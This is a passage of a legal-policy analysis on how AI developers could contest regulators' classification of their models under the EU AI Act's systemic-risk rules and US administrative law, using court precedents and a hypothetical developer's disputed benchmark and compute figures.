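The Commission's guidelines also add a test that isn't in Article 52: whether the developer's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The wording comes from the DMA, under which a company that passes the test can get a fuller investigation. The AI Act has no such intermediate stage. A developer could object that the Commission has no authority to set a stricter standard than Article 52 does. The Commission could reply that Article 52 already requires the developer to "demonstrate" its case, a standard that is not much easier to meet.

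The extra duties apply from when the model meets the condition, and submitting arguments doesn't suspend them. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties continue. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer. It can reverse that decision later if the developer's information was substantially incomplete or misleading. Article 52 sets no deadline for either decision.

For a model below the compute threshold, the Commission usually has to act first by designating the model under the criteria in Annex XIII. Because no presumption applies, the Commission must justify the designation with evidence.

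| | Model above 10²⁵ operations | Model designated under Annex XIII |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to make the case | The developer | The Commission |
| When the duties begin | When the model meets the condition | When the Commission informs the developer |
| First chance to object | With the notice | Before the Commission decides |
| Reassessment | No express right | After six months, for new reasons |

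A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but doesn't have to reassess the model. A decline in the model's standing as competitors improve would probably qualify as a new reason. A mistake in the original test might not, because it existed before the decision, even if nobody had noticed it.

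Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's Article 52 page links to the guidelines but not to a list, and no designation appears to be public. Compliance websites can list the models they believe are above the threshold, but those lists don't show what the Commission has decided. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any developer has contested its classification or succeeded in doing so.

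### The right to be heard

Regulation 2026/1755, which the European Commission adopted in July, gives developers firmer procedural rights, but only in proceedings that could end in a fine. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

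These rights don't apply to a decision that only classifies a model. But a developer facing a Commission fine for failing to notify could use them to argue that it had no duty to notify. The EU's courts can also cancel or change a fine based on their own assessment. Waiting until then to contest a classification is risky, because fines under Article 101 can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

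In a dispute about classification alone, the developer has to rely on general EU law. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Commission to hear a company before taking an individual decision against it, to give the company access to its file, and to give reasons for the decision. In its guidelines, the Commission promises to share a draft of any decision to reject a developer's arguments, but it doesn't say how long the developer will have to comment.

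Article 13 of the new regulation covers every time limit that the Commission sets under the AI Act. The Commission must take account of the right to be heard, and can extend a limit if the developer gives good reasons. It can't use this power to extend the two-week deadline for the notice, because the Act itself sets that deadline.

A developer could have little time to comment. In the DMA case about TikTok, the Commission sent its preliminary views to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, on 26 July 2023, and ByteDance replied a week later. The General Court (2024) rejected ByteDance's complaint that the Commission had infringed its rights of defence. An AI developer could argue that it should get more time, because the DMA sets a tight deadline for the Commission's decision and Article 52 of the AI Act doesn't.

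To win on the right to be heard, the company normally has to show both that the Commission breached that right and that the outcome might otherwise have been different. The company should therefore keep a record of what it would have submitted.

### Suing the Commission

A developer would bring an action for annulment in the EU's General Court, and the loser could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can annul a decision but can't reclassify the model themselves, so the Commission may take a new decision and reach the same result.

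A developer has two months from notification of the decision, plus ten days, to challenge it in court. If the Commission designates a model and notifies the developer on 1 March 2027, the developer must sue by 11 May but can't ask for reassessment until September. A developer that waits for reassessment before suing therefore loses the chance to challenge the original decision.

Suing doesn't suspend the duties either. A company can ask for interim measures, but it must show that it has an arguable case and would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. ByteDance's request failed. Amazon won a delay to a duty to publish information about its advertisers under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate law on online platforms, but the Court of Justice overturned the delay, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

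The judges decide for themselves what the law means, for example whether "the most advanced models" covers the models of one company or ten. But on complex technical judgements they defer to the Commission, and annul its decision only for a manifest error of assessment. To prove such an error, the developer has to show that the Commission's conclusion is implausible. Showing that another competent expert would have preferred a different test isn't enough.

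EU judges still check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. They also check the procedure and the Commission's reasons. Companies that win technical cases against the Commission often win on these points, without persuading the court to prefer their science.

### TikTok and the strength of a rebuttal

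The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets thresholds for size and users. The company must be worth at least €75 billion or have a yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion. It must also run a service that has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. TikTok had 125 million users in 2022.

In court, ByteDance accepted that it passed the thresholds but argued that they were misleading in its case. Its turnover in the EU was below €7.5 billion, and it attributed most of its market value to its business in China. It also described TikTok as a challenger to established platforms. It said that doubts about the presumption should be enough to require the Commission to investigate further.

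The General Court disagreed and held that the company has to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. But it rejected two stricter readings of the law. A company doesn't have to disprove the presumption definitively, and its evidence doesn't have to be numerical, as long as it relates directly to what the thresholds are meant to show.

ByteDance appealed, and a panel of 15 judges heard the case in May 2026. ByteDance's lawyer said that 70 to 80 percent of TikTok's users also used several other platforms, so businesses could reach them elsewhere (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). The Commission replied that some groups of users may still depend on TikTok. It also argued that ByteDance was asking the court to reconsider the facts, which an appeal doesn't allow (The Next Web, 2026, *TikTok asks Europe's top court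 to scrap its gatekeeper status*).

Advocate General Biondi, who advises the court, proposed on 15 October 2026 that it dismiss the appeal. His opinion doesn't bind the judges and covers only some of ByteDance's arguments. According to *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026), he would keep the "high degree of plausibility" standard and require arguments with "no easily identifiable weaknesses". A company would have to submit all its evidence with its notification. But if its arguments met the standard, the Commission would have to open an investigation.

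Schrepel, a competition law scholar, points out how far this departs from ordinary competition law, in which the authority bears the burden of proof and a company can produce new evidence in court. He found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" in only one of 1,061 judgments, the one under appeal. The departure is easier to justify for platforms than for AI, because a platform knows how many users it had last year, while an AI developer may have to produce its evidence before it has trained the model. If the courts apply the same rule to Article 52, they should at least let developers add real test results once they have them.

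### Zalando and the cost of poor records

The DSA puts stricter duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission counted more than 83 million for Zalando, a German online fashion shop, while Zalando claimed about 30 million.

Zalando sells its own stock alongside other sellers' products, and the General Court agreed with the company that only the other sellers' part is an "online platform" under the DSA. Zalando estimated that part's visitors at 30 million, based on the other sellers' share of sales. But it couldn't separate visitors who had seen other sellers' information from those who hadn't, partly because both kinds of product could appear on the same page. In September 2025, the court ruled that the Commission could therefore count all visitors (CJEU, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23*, 2025).

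Zalando also objected that the law had no common counting method. Euronews (2025) reported six months before the judgment that the Commission could have adopted one by delegated act but hadn't. The court still rejected the argument that the rules were too uncertain. Zalando's appeal was pending in October 2026, according to Peers. The adult site Stripchat lost its challenge that month, and Amazon has also lost one and appealed. The Commission added ChatGPT to the services under the DSA's stricter rules in August 2026, so user counts already matter to at least one AI developer.

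A developer could face the same problem as Zalando when it counts training compute. Suppose its chips performed 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and it says that 4 × 10²⁴ of them went to failed experiments, which it is allowed to exclude. That would leave 9 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. If the developer has no logs that separate the experiments from the training, the Commission could cite the Zalando ruling and count the whole amount. The ruling concerns a different law, but its reasoning applies well here because only the developer could have kept the records.

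### Facebook, TikTok and the wrong kind of act

A week after the Zalando judgment, Meta and TikTok won a case about the Commission's method for counting their users. The DSA makes very large platforms pay a yearly fee that covers the Commission's costs of monitoring them, and each platform's share depends partly on its number of users. The Commission had worked out a common method for estimating those numbers and put it in the individual decisions that set the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

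The General Court annulled the decisions because the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the member states can block. The judges didn't object to the fee itself. They kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgment became final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly.

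Together with Zalando, this means the Commission can classify a platform without a common method, but must use the right legal form if it wants a method that applies to everyone. The AI Act also provides for benchmarks to be added by delegated act, so if the Commission instead set a passing score in guidelines and applied it automatically, a developer could challenge it on the same ground. The Commission would face less legal risk if it treated the score as one piece of evidence for a designation under Annex XIII.

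### Titanium dioxide and the missing factor

In 2019 the Commission classified some powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment found in paint, as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. Producers and users of the pigment challenged the decision.

The dispute centred on a study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing in the particles. If the particles had overloaded the rats' lungs, the overload itself might have caused the tumours, and the study would be poor evidence that the substance is inherently carcinogenic. The EU's scientific committee calculated how much space the particles took up by dividing their mass by their density. It used the density of single particles, although the particles form clumps that contain empty space. If half of a clump is empty, it takes up twice as much space as the committee calculated. The committee could therefore have badly underestimated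 the overload.

The General Court annulled the classification in 2022 because the committee had failed to take this into account. France and the Commission appealed, and in August 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed their appeals, which ended the case. It found that the General Court had overstepped its role in part of its analysis, but agreed that the committee hadn't considered everything relevant to the study. Judges can therefore annul a decision because experts overlooked a relevant factor, but they shouldn't do the experts' calculation themselves.

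A more recent DMA case applied a similar standard to changing facts. The Commission designated Meta's Marketplace in September 2023, using data from the previous three years. On 31 July, five weeks before the decision, Meta had limited how many listings each user could publish, which removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23* (2026), the General Court annulled the Marketplace designation in June 2026 because the Commission hadn't properly analysed the change or explained its effect. The court upheld the designation of Meta's Messenger.

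Meta gained little from winning. The Commission had already removed Marketplace from the list in April 2025 because it no longer had enough business users, as Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation* (2026) reported. Zalando waited more than two years for a judgment, and ByteDance, which sued in November 2023, was still waiting for a final one in October 2026. An AI developer could easily face the same delay, during which its model could go from leading to mediocre, since that can happen within months.

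### A disputed capability score

Suppose a developer called Norvane has trained a model using 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The AI Office tests the model and combines the results using the Joint Research Centre's example formula. The model scores 1.01, which is above the threshold of 0.98, GPT-4o's score. The Commission sends Norvane a draft decision to designate the model.

Norvane's engineers find that three of the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond have wrong answers in the marking key, and that the model got credit for matching them. Correcting the key lowers its result from 89 correct answers to 86 and its combined score to 0.96. Norvane has other complaints too:

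| Norvane's argument | Closest precedent | Prospects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The marking key is wrong | Titanium dioxide | Good, if the Commission ignores the evidence and the error could change the result |
| The Commission ignored a weaker version that replaced the model last month | Marketplace | Good, though the Commission could test the new version and designate it again |
| The formula needed a delegated act | The Meta and TikTok fees | Good if the score decided the case alone, weak if it was one factor |
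| The AI Office should have tested at a lower effort setting | None of these cases | Poor, if the higher setting is a reasonable choice |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | None of these cases | Poor, because a refusal doesn't remove a capability |

Norvane should send the Commission its evidence about the marking key before the decision is final. If the Commission checks the questions and explains why it disagrees, a court will probably defer to it. If the Commission doesn't respond to the evidence, Norvane can argue that it overlooked a relevant factor and gave inadequate reasons.

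The Commission could also rely on the number of business users. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. If Norvane has 14,000, the Commission could argue that three wrong answers don't affect the outcome. It would have to cite the user figure in the decision, because the court reviews the reasons the Commission gave at the time.

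Splitting its product into several models, each with fewer users, may not help Norvane. Apple made a related argument about the versions of its App Store for different devices, but the General Court treated them as one service in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Commission's guidelines also treat later versions from the same pre-training run as one model.

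Proving the same marking error would help Norvane much less if it had used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, because it would then have to rebut the presumption. A corrected score of 0.96 against a threshold of 0.98 would suggest that the model was below the threshold, but such a small gap would hardly call the presumption into question "manifestly". Norvane would have to prove within two weeks, using test results, that its model was clearly weaker than its training compute suggests.

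## How far would US courts defer to a technical finding about a model?

No American court is known to have reviewed an agency's finding that an AI model crossed a capability threshold. Federal law doesn't yet attach a mandatory duty to such a finding, although pending bills would. The best guides are therefore older court cases about pollution, dams and cars.

A developer could argue that a federal agency misread the statute, that its technical conclusion was unreasonable, or that it never specified the test properly. Federal judges interpret statutes for themselves but defer heavily to agencies on technical conclusions. They have also ruled against an agency for specifying a test badly, even when nobody disputed the measurement.

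These rules apply to federal agencies. Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General has to sue for a penalty, so a court would decide on the evidence whether the developer broke the law and would have no agency finding to defer to.

### What the statute means

Suppose Congress regulated models with "dangerous capabilities", and an agency decided that these include writing persuasive propaganda. From 1984 to 2024, judges would have assessed that interpretation using the test from *Chevron*, a Supreme Court case. They first asked whether Congress had answered the precise question. If it hadn't, they had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency, even if they would have chosen another.

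The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". He wrote that an ambiguous phrase doesn't show that Congress wanted the agency to settle its meaning, because many ambiguities are accidental, and that courts decide what a statute means even when its subject is technical. The agency's view can still persuade a judge, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed, has kept to it since, or bases it on facts within its expertise.

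Congress can still give the decision to the agency. One statute requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that term by regulation. Others use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then determines the limits of the agency's power and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Overruling *Chevron* left this discretion intact because *Chevron* never governed discretion that Congress expressly delegates, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) points out.

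The wording of an AI law could therefore determine whether a judge or an agency defines its key terms. If a statute said only that it covered models with "dangerous cyber capabilities", a judge would decide what the phrase means. If it added "as the agency defines by regulation", the agency could choose a benchmark and a passing score, but it couldn't use that power to regulate a model for infringing copyright.

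### Whether the finding is reasonable

A court must set aside an agency's conclusion if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, judges ask whether the agency considered the important aspects of the problem and whether its explanation fits the evidence. A conclusion can pass this test even if the judges would have reached a different one.

The classic case supporting deference is *Baltimore Gas* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no significant radiation into the environment. The Supreme Court upheld the rule even though nobody could be sure the assumption was true. It held that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science".

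An AI finding often combines a measurement with a prediction. For example, an agency might find that a model solved 104 of 200 hacking tasks and predict that a model with this score could help an amateur shut down a power station. Under *Baltimore Gas*, a court would defer more to the prediction, even though the evidence for it is usually weaker.

Six years later, in *Marsh*, the Supreme Court let an agency rely on its own experts when other evidence pointed the other way. Opponents of a dam in Oregon had cited new documents suggesting that it would harm fish more than the Army Corps of Engineers had expected, but the Corps' experts disagreed. An agency regulating AI could similarly prefer its own evaluators to the developer's, provided that it looked seriously at the new evidence.

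The agency still has to answer serious objections. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a plan to reduce ozone pollution that drifts between states. The EPA had designed the plan for 23 states, but other court rulings had put it on hold in 12 of them. The court found, by five votes to four, that the EPA probably hadn't adequately explained why the same limits still made sense for the rest. Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, writing that the EPA's method didn't appear to depend on the number of states.

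An AI agency could make the same mistake with a scoring formula like the Joint Research Centre's, whose weights depend on which models are used to calculate them. If a third of those models turned out to have contaminated results, the agency would need to explain why the threshold was still sound.

A year after *Ohio*, the Supreme Court deferred much more to an agency in *Seven County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The National Environmental Policy Act required a "detailed" statement of the project's environmental effects, and the Surface Transportation Board produced one of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, blocked the project, partly because the Board hadn't fully considered the extra drilling and refining the railway would cause.

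The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2025. All eight participating justices agreed on the result, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion had the support of only five, including him. He wrote that courts should not "micromanage" reasonable agency choices about what to study and in how much depth. Even a flawed statement wouldn't justify blocking a project, he wrote, unless there was reason to think the agency might have rejected the project if the statement had been sound.

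The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* suggests that *Loper Bright* and *Seven County* could be complementary, with courts deciding what statutes mean and agencies leading on technical judgements. Someone must still decide which kind of question a case raises. *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), a case comment in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the Supreme Court called the meaning of "detailed" a question of law, then within a few sentences let the agency decide how much detail was enough. The comment objects that judges can now choose the category, and therefore the amount of deference, almost at will.

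A phrase like "high-impact capabilities" would be just as hard to categorise. A developer would argue that its meaning is a question of law, which a judge decides without deferring to the agency, while the agency would argue that it was only applying the phrase to test results.

Agencies can still lose in court after *Seven County*. A trial court later rejected a US Forest Service plan because the agency had judged how protective the plan was without establishing where its temporary roads would go, according to Mondaq's *How Much Deference to Agency NEPA Decisions After Seven County*. The lawyer who described the ruling doubted it would survive an appeal.

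Courts have also disagreed in a national security dispute over whether the government could designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, which is a judgement about security rather than about a benchmark.

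### A gas model for a solid chemical

The D.C. Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994) shows a limit to judicial deference on technical methods. The EPA had to decide which of 189 air pollutants were "high risk", a label that limited how far companies could use cuts in other pollutants to meet their targets. It built one computer model of how a typical pollutant spreads from a typical factory. The EPA assumed that ten tons a year leave a single ten-metre chimney as a gas at 20°C, and the model predicted a concentration of 5.02 micrograms per cubic metre nearby.

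The EPA used that figure for every pollutant. If it was at least ten times the level people could safely breathe for a lifetime, the EPA generally treated the pollutant as high risk. For MDI, a chemical used to make polyurethane foam, the safe level was 0.05 micrograms. The predicted concentration was about a hundred times that, so the EPA put MDI on the list.

But MDI is a solid at both 20°C and 37°C. It rarely evaporates and usually spreads as fine particles. When manufacturers pointed this out, the EPA replied, without citing evidence, that factories probably emit it at higher temperatures. The agency had also dropped a proposed "reality check" against actual emissions and dismissed data showing that no plant emitted ten tons a year.

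The judges accepted that a model has to simplify and that an agency needn't defend it afresh for every chemical. They even accepted the assumption of a single chimney, because the manufacturers hadn't shown that MDI was unusual in escaping from many places at once. But they required some rational relationship between the model and the substance, and the EPA had shown none. The agency had also promised to list only chemicals with serious health effects, then listed MDI because of nasal irritation in rats. The court cancelled the listing on both grounds.

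Parts of the ruling rely on *Chevron* to interpret the statute, but the objection to the gas model doesn't. A later hazardous-waste case also went partly against the EPA. The D.C. Circuit (2000) found the agency's toxicity test valid for some wastes and invalid for others, with one judge dissenting on that point.

The most useful part of the 1994 ruling for AI is its sliding scale. The more inflexibly an agency applies a model, the more closely the court will examine the agency's response to specific evidence that the model fits poorly. An agency that classified every AI model automatically from one combined score would therefore face closer review than one that weighed the score alongside each model's particular features. Its decisions would be easier for companies to predict but might be harder to defend in court.

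### A crash-test dummy with an unspecified neck

In the early 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers to protect passengers without relying on them to fasten seat belts. By August 1975 every new car would have to pass a set of crash tests, which in practice meant installing airbags. The tests included a crash into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour, and instruments in a dummy would measure the forces on its head and chest.

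Carmakers challenged the rule in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). The Sixth Circuit ruled against them on the largest questions, holding that NHTSA could require technology that wasn't yet ready and that it had enough evidence to prefer airbags to belts. At the time, only about 20 to 30 percent of people wore lap belts, and 1 to 5 percent wore lap and shoulder belts together.

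The carmakers won their challenge to the crash-test dummy because Congress had required safety standards to be "stated in objective terms", and the dummy's specification left out too much. The neck could be stiff or flexible, which changed the forces on the head, and the chest and the construction of the head could vary widely. Two dummies could therefore meet the specification and give different results for the same car. The engineering committee behind the specification had warned that it was only a guide.

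NHTSA replied that the dummy was the best available and that a better specification would follow. It also promised not to penalise a carmaker that had run its own test properly if differences between the dummies explained the different results. The court called this promise "illusory", because officials would have to judge whether the test was proper and what had caused the difference. The court struck out the paragraph on the dummy and told NHTSA to delay the airbag requirement until a reasonable time after it had specified a better dummy.

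Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He feared the ruling would indefinitely postpone a device that could save lives, and thought "objective" meant only "measurable". Under the majority's much stricter definition, a test must give identical results under identical conditions, and compliance must depend on instruments, not human opinion.

Many AI evaluations would fail that definition. A model can give different answers to the same question, and human experts or other AI models often mark the answers. Like the dummy's neck, the software around a model can greatly change the result while the model stays the same. An agency could reduce the problem by requiring the same software, settings and number of attempts each time, and by averaging the results. Unscripted probing by experts would be much harder to defend.

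However, the Sixth Circuit was interpreting a car safety law that required "objective" tests. If an AI statute didn't include that requirement, the court's definition wouldn't automatically apply. A developer would then have to argue that an unrepeatable test is arbitrary, which is a weaker argument because agencies can reasonably rely on imperfect evidence.

### A seat-belt test that nobody had described

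Chrysler won another case about testing 26 years later, in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998). Chrysler's lawyer was John Roberts, who later wrote the opinion in *Loper Bright*.

A rule required seat-belt anchorages to withstand a pull that rose to 3,000 pounds over 30 seconds and then held for another ten. The tester fastened the belt around a pelvis-shaped metal block and pulled on the block. The rule didn't specify where on the seat to put the block. Chrysler put it against the seat back, passed the test in 1993, and certified its 1995 Cirrus and Stratus cars.

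In July 1995 a laboratory working for NHTSA ran the test with the block further forward. After about 24 seconds, at 2,829 pounds, an anchorage pulled completely out of the floor, according to the trial court. Chrysler got similar results when it repeated the test with the block forward, so the two sides agreed about the measurement. NHTSA demanded a recall of about 91,000 cars, and the trial judge ordered one.

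The D.C. Circuit reversed the order, because the government can't deprive a company of property for breaking a rule that didn't give fair notice of what it required. The court treated an expensive recall as a loss of property, like a fine. It asked whether a carmaker acting in good faith could have identified the required position with "ascertainable certainty".

NHTSA cited a 1991 notice that cars must pass with belts and other features at any adjustment. It also argued that Chrysler should have worked out the block's position from a different safety standard, which described belts that fit everyone from an average six-year-old to a very large man. But the notice didn't mention the block, and NHTSA's own diagram showed it against the seat back, where the agency had placed it in earlier tests. Even the laboratory's test hadn't fully matched the position that NHTSA now said was correct. The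 judges wrote that Chrysler could not reasonably have guessed what NHTSA wanted.

They also stressed that NHTSA hadn't said the cars had a safety defect, which would have been a separate ground for a recall. Unclear test instructions wouldn't necessarily stop the agency from using another legal power to act against a dangerous product.

The law on fair notice was also less settled than this ruling suggests. Ringgenberg (New York University Law Review, 1999) found two conflicting lines of D.C. Circuit cases. The older line lets agencies apply a new interpretation of a rule to past conduct if the public interest is important enough, while the newer one, typified by the Chrysler case, requires fair warning. The Supreme Court moved closer to the newer line in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), when it told judges not to defer to an agency's new interpretation of its own rule if the interpretation would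 unfairly surprise the people the rule covers.

### Could a private evaluator decide?

An agency with few specialists might want a private organisation to run its tests, but the Constitution and the statute limit how much of the decision the agency can hand over.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, for instance in rural areas. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and a private non-profit company forecasts how much the fund will need. The challengers argued that Congress had given the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) too much power over these payments, and that the FCC had passed too much of that power to the private company.

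The challengers lost six to three. The court held that Congress had given the FCC adequate guidance and that the company only advised. The company follows the FCC's rules, and the FCC can revise its forecasts and is responsible for the final charge. The court accepted this arrangement even though, under those rules, the charge takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days.

Congress let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, and the Federal Trade Commission could reject them only if they were inconsistent with the statute. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this gave a private body too much power. Congress then let the commission change the rules itself, and in 2023 the Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law.

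An arrangement that the Constitution permits may still need authorization from Congress. The D.C. Circuit held in 2004 that agencies can get facts and advice from outsiders, but normally can't let them make the decision unless a statute allows it.

These cases suggest that a private evaluator could test an AI model and recommend its classification, as long as officials could check the work and reject the result. A law that tied duties to the latest version of a privately owned benchmark would be riskier. If a statute had set a threshold on FrontierMath's hardest tier, for example, Epoch AI's corrections to the problems could have changed which companies were regulated, without any official approving the change. An agency could avoid this by adopting one version in a regulation and approving each revision, though that would delay corrections to a faulty test.

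### A disputed score in an American court

Suppose Congress lets an agency regulate models with "serious cyberattack capability, as the agency defines by regulation". The agency defines that capability as solving at least half of a set of 200 hacking tasks. Norvane, the invented developer from the EU example, tests its new model and reports 88 successes, or 44 percent. The agency repeats the test and gets 104 successes, or 52 percent. It classifies the model as dangerous and fines Norvane $1 million for not declaring it.

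Norvane argues that "serious" attacks are those that could cause deaths, while many of the tasks involve stealing passwords. Because Congress asked the agency to define the term, a court would probably ask only whether the definition is within the statute's limits. Stolen passwords can plausibly lead to serious attacks. If the statute lacked the words "as the agency defines by regulation", the court would choose the best interpretation itself, and Norvane would have a better chance.

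Norvane also objects that 52 percent is too close to the threshold. If the 200 tasks are a sample of all the tasks the agency might have set, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the model's true ability could be below 50 percent. This argument would probably fail, because agencies can act without certainty and this one could reasonably adopt a rule that relies on the measured score alone. The agency's position would be stronger if the statute covered models that "may" be dangerous, because in the MDI case the D.C. Circuit read that word as a sign that Congress expected the list to include too much.

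Norvane's next argument is stronger. The agency gave the model internet access, and the logs show that in 14 of its successes the model copied a published solution it found online. Without those tasks, the model solved 90 of 186, or 48.4 percent. The agency could reply that real attackers also search the internet, or it could rerun the 14 tasks offline. A court would probably accept either response. If the agency replied only that it still considered the test appropriate, it would repeat the EPA's mistake with MDI.

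The two sides got different scores mainly because the agency let the model generate up to ten million tokens per task and Norvane allowed one million. The regulation doesn't set a limit, and the agency's published example used one million. The token limit closely resembles the position of the metal block, so Norvane has a good chance of overturning the fine.

Norvane has less chance of using the same argument to escape the classification. If the duties apply only from now on, the decision itself tells Norvane what it must do, and the company isn't penalized for failing to guess this earlier. Norvane could still call the ten-million limit arbitrary, but the agency could answer that criminals won't stop at one million. Even if Norvane won, the agency could put the limit in the regulation and test the model again.

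### How much deference would be wise?

In a 2016 article, *Thin Rationality Review*, Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule made a general case for judicial deference to agencies. They argued that agencies often have to make choices the evidence can't settle, and that judges shouldn't demand reasons nobody could give. An AI agency might have good reasons to set a threshold at roughly half the tasks, but no scientific reason to choose 50 percent over 52. If judges required one, they would have to reject any threshold the agency chose.

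Damien Schiff and Charles Yates, in the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, welcome the Supreme Court's rejection of intrusive review because such review had often stopped federal projects. Deference in that case protected a railway that an agency had approved. Deference to a finding that a model is dangerous would instead protect a restriction on a company, so people who dislike regulation may be less keen on it.

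Judges may also be less willing to defer to an AI regulator. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, contrasts the decision's "sweeping deference" with the Supreme Court's growing hostility to agencies elsewhere, and notes that the Court has always interpreted the National Environmental Policy Act narrowly. If that history explains the result, an AI regulator shouldn't count on the same deference.

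Wendy Wagner argued in a 1995 article on toxic chemicals that agencies present policy choices as if science had settled them, partly because courts defer to science. Agencies would be strongly tempted to do the same with AI. A benchmark score can't determine how much help to a hacker is too much, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable. In 2011, Emily Hammond Meazell argued against extreme deference to agency science and said courts should make agencies explain their technical reasoning in terms that outsiders can follow. Judges could do that without choosing the threshold themselves.

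The best evidence that strict judicial review can do harm comes from car safety regulation. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that defeats in court pushed NHTSA away from writing new safety standards and towards recalling cars already on the road. If courts reviewed its findings strictly, an AI agency might similarly stop setting thresholds in advance and act only after something went wrong.

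But the dummy ruling explains only part of the delay to airbags. NHTSA was able to supply what the court had asked for fairly quickly, publishing a much fuller specification in August 1973, about eight months after the decision. The D.C. Circuit later wrote in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* that the 1972 rule failed "both in the courts and in Congress". Later administrations postponed or withdrew its successors. An AI agency could avoid the same defeat in court by publishing its test settings before it enforces the threshold.

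## Can anyone besides the developer challenge a result?

If a faulty test puts a harmless model in a stricter legal tier, the burden falls on one company, which knows about it and can hire lawyers. If the fault leaves a dangerous model out of that tier, the people harmed by a resulting cyberattack or accident can't know in advance that they will be affected, and they may never learn that the regulator made a mistake.

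This imbalance affects which errors get corrected. Suppose a regulator wrongly includes five models and wrongly leaves out five others. If developers get four of the wrong inclusions corrected and nobody contests the omissions, one wrong inclusion and five omissions remain. Although every correction was right, the remaining errors mostly favour developers. Officials who expect only developers to sue also have a reason to decide doubtful cases in developers' favour.

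### Complaints and alerts in the EU

The AI Act offers outsiders several ways to raise a concern, but only one deals directly with a model being placed in the wrong tier.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downstream complaint | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | Developers' duties under Articles 53 to 55 |
| General complaints tool | Anyone | AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises, but not Articles 53 to 55 |
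| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a company that provides or uses AI | Violations that could endanger rights, health or public trust |
| Qualified alert | A majority of the Act's scientific panel | A concrete EU-wide risk, or a model that meets the conditions for the stricter tier |

A company that sells a medical chatbot built on another company's model is a "downstream provider" and has a right to complain under Article 89(2). Its complaint must set out the facts, the rules involved and why the company thinks the developer broke them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts only complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain developers' main duties. This excludes complaints about the rules on classification and notification,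 which are in Articles 51 and 52.

A downstream company that suspects a false compute count could raise the issue indirectly by complaining that the developer hasn't done the systemic risk assessment that Article 55 requires. The Commission would then have to decide whether the model belongs in the stricter tier. The company could also argue against a narrow reading of the complaint channel, because Article 89(2) covers any infringement of the Act.

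Few companies may want to file a complaint. The European Commission treats complaints confidentially but doesn't accept anonymous ones, and a company whose product depends on a developer's model has good reason not to annoy that developer. The complainant also has far weaker rights than the developer. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint, its Regulation 2026/1755 requires it to let the complainant comment before closing them without a fine. But only the developer has a right to see the file, and the regulation gives the complainant no right to comment if the Commission never opens proceedings.

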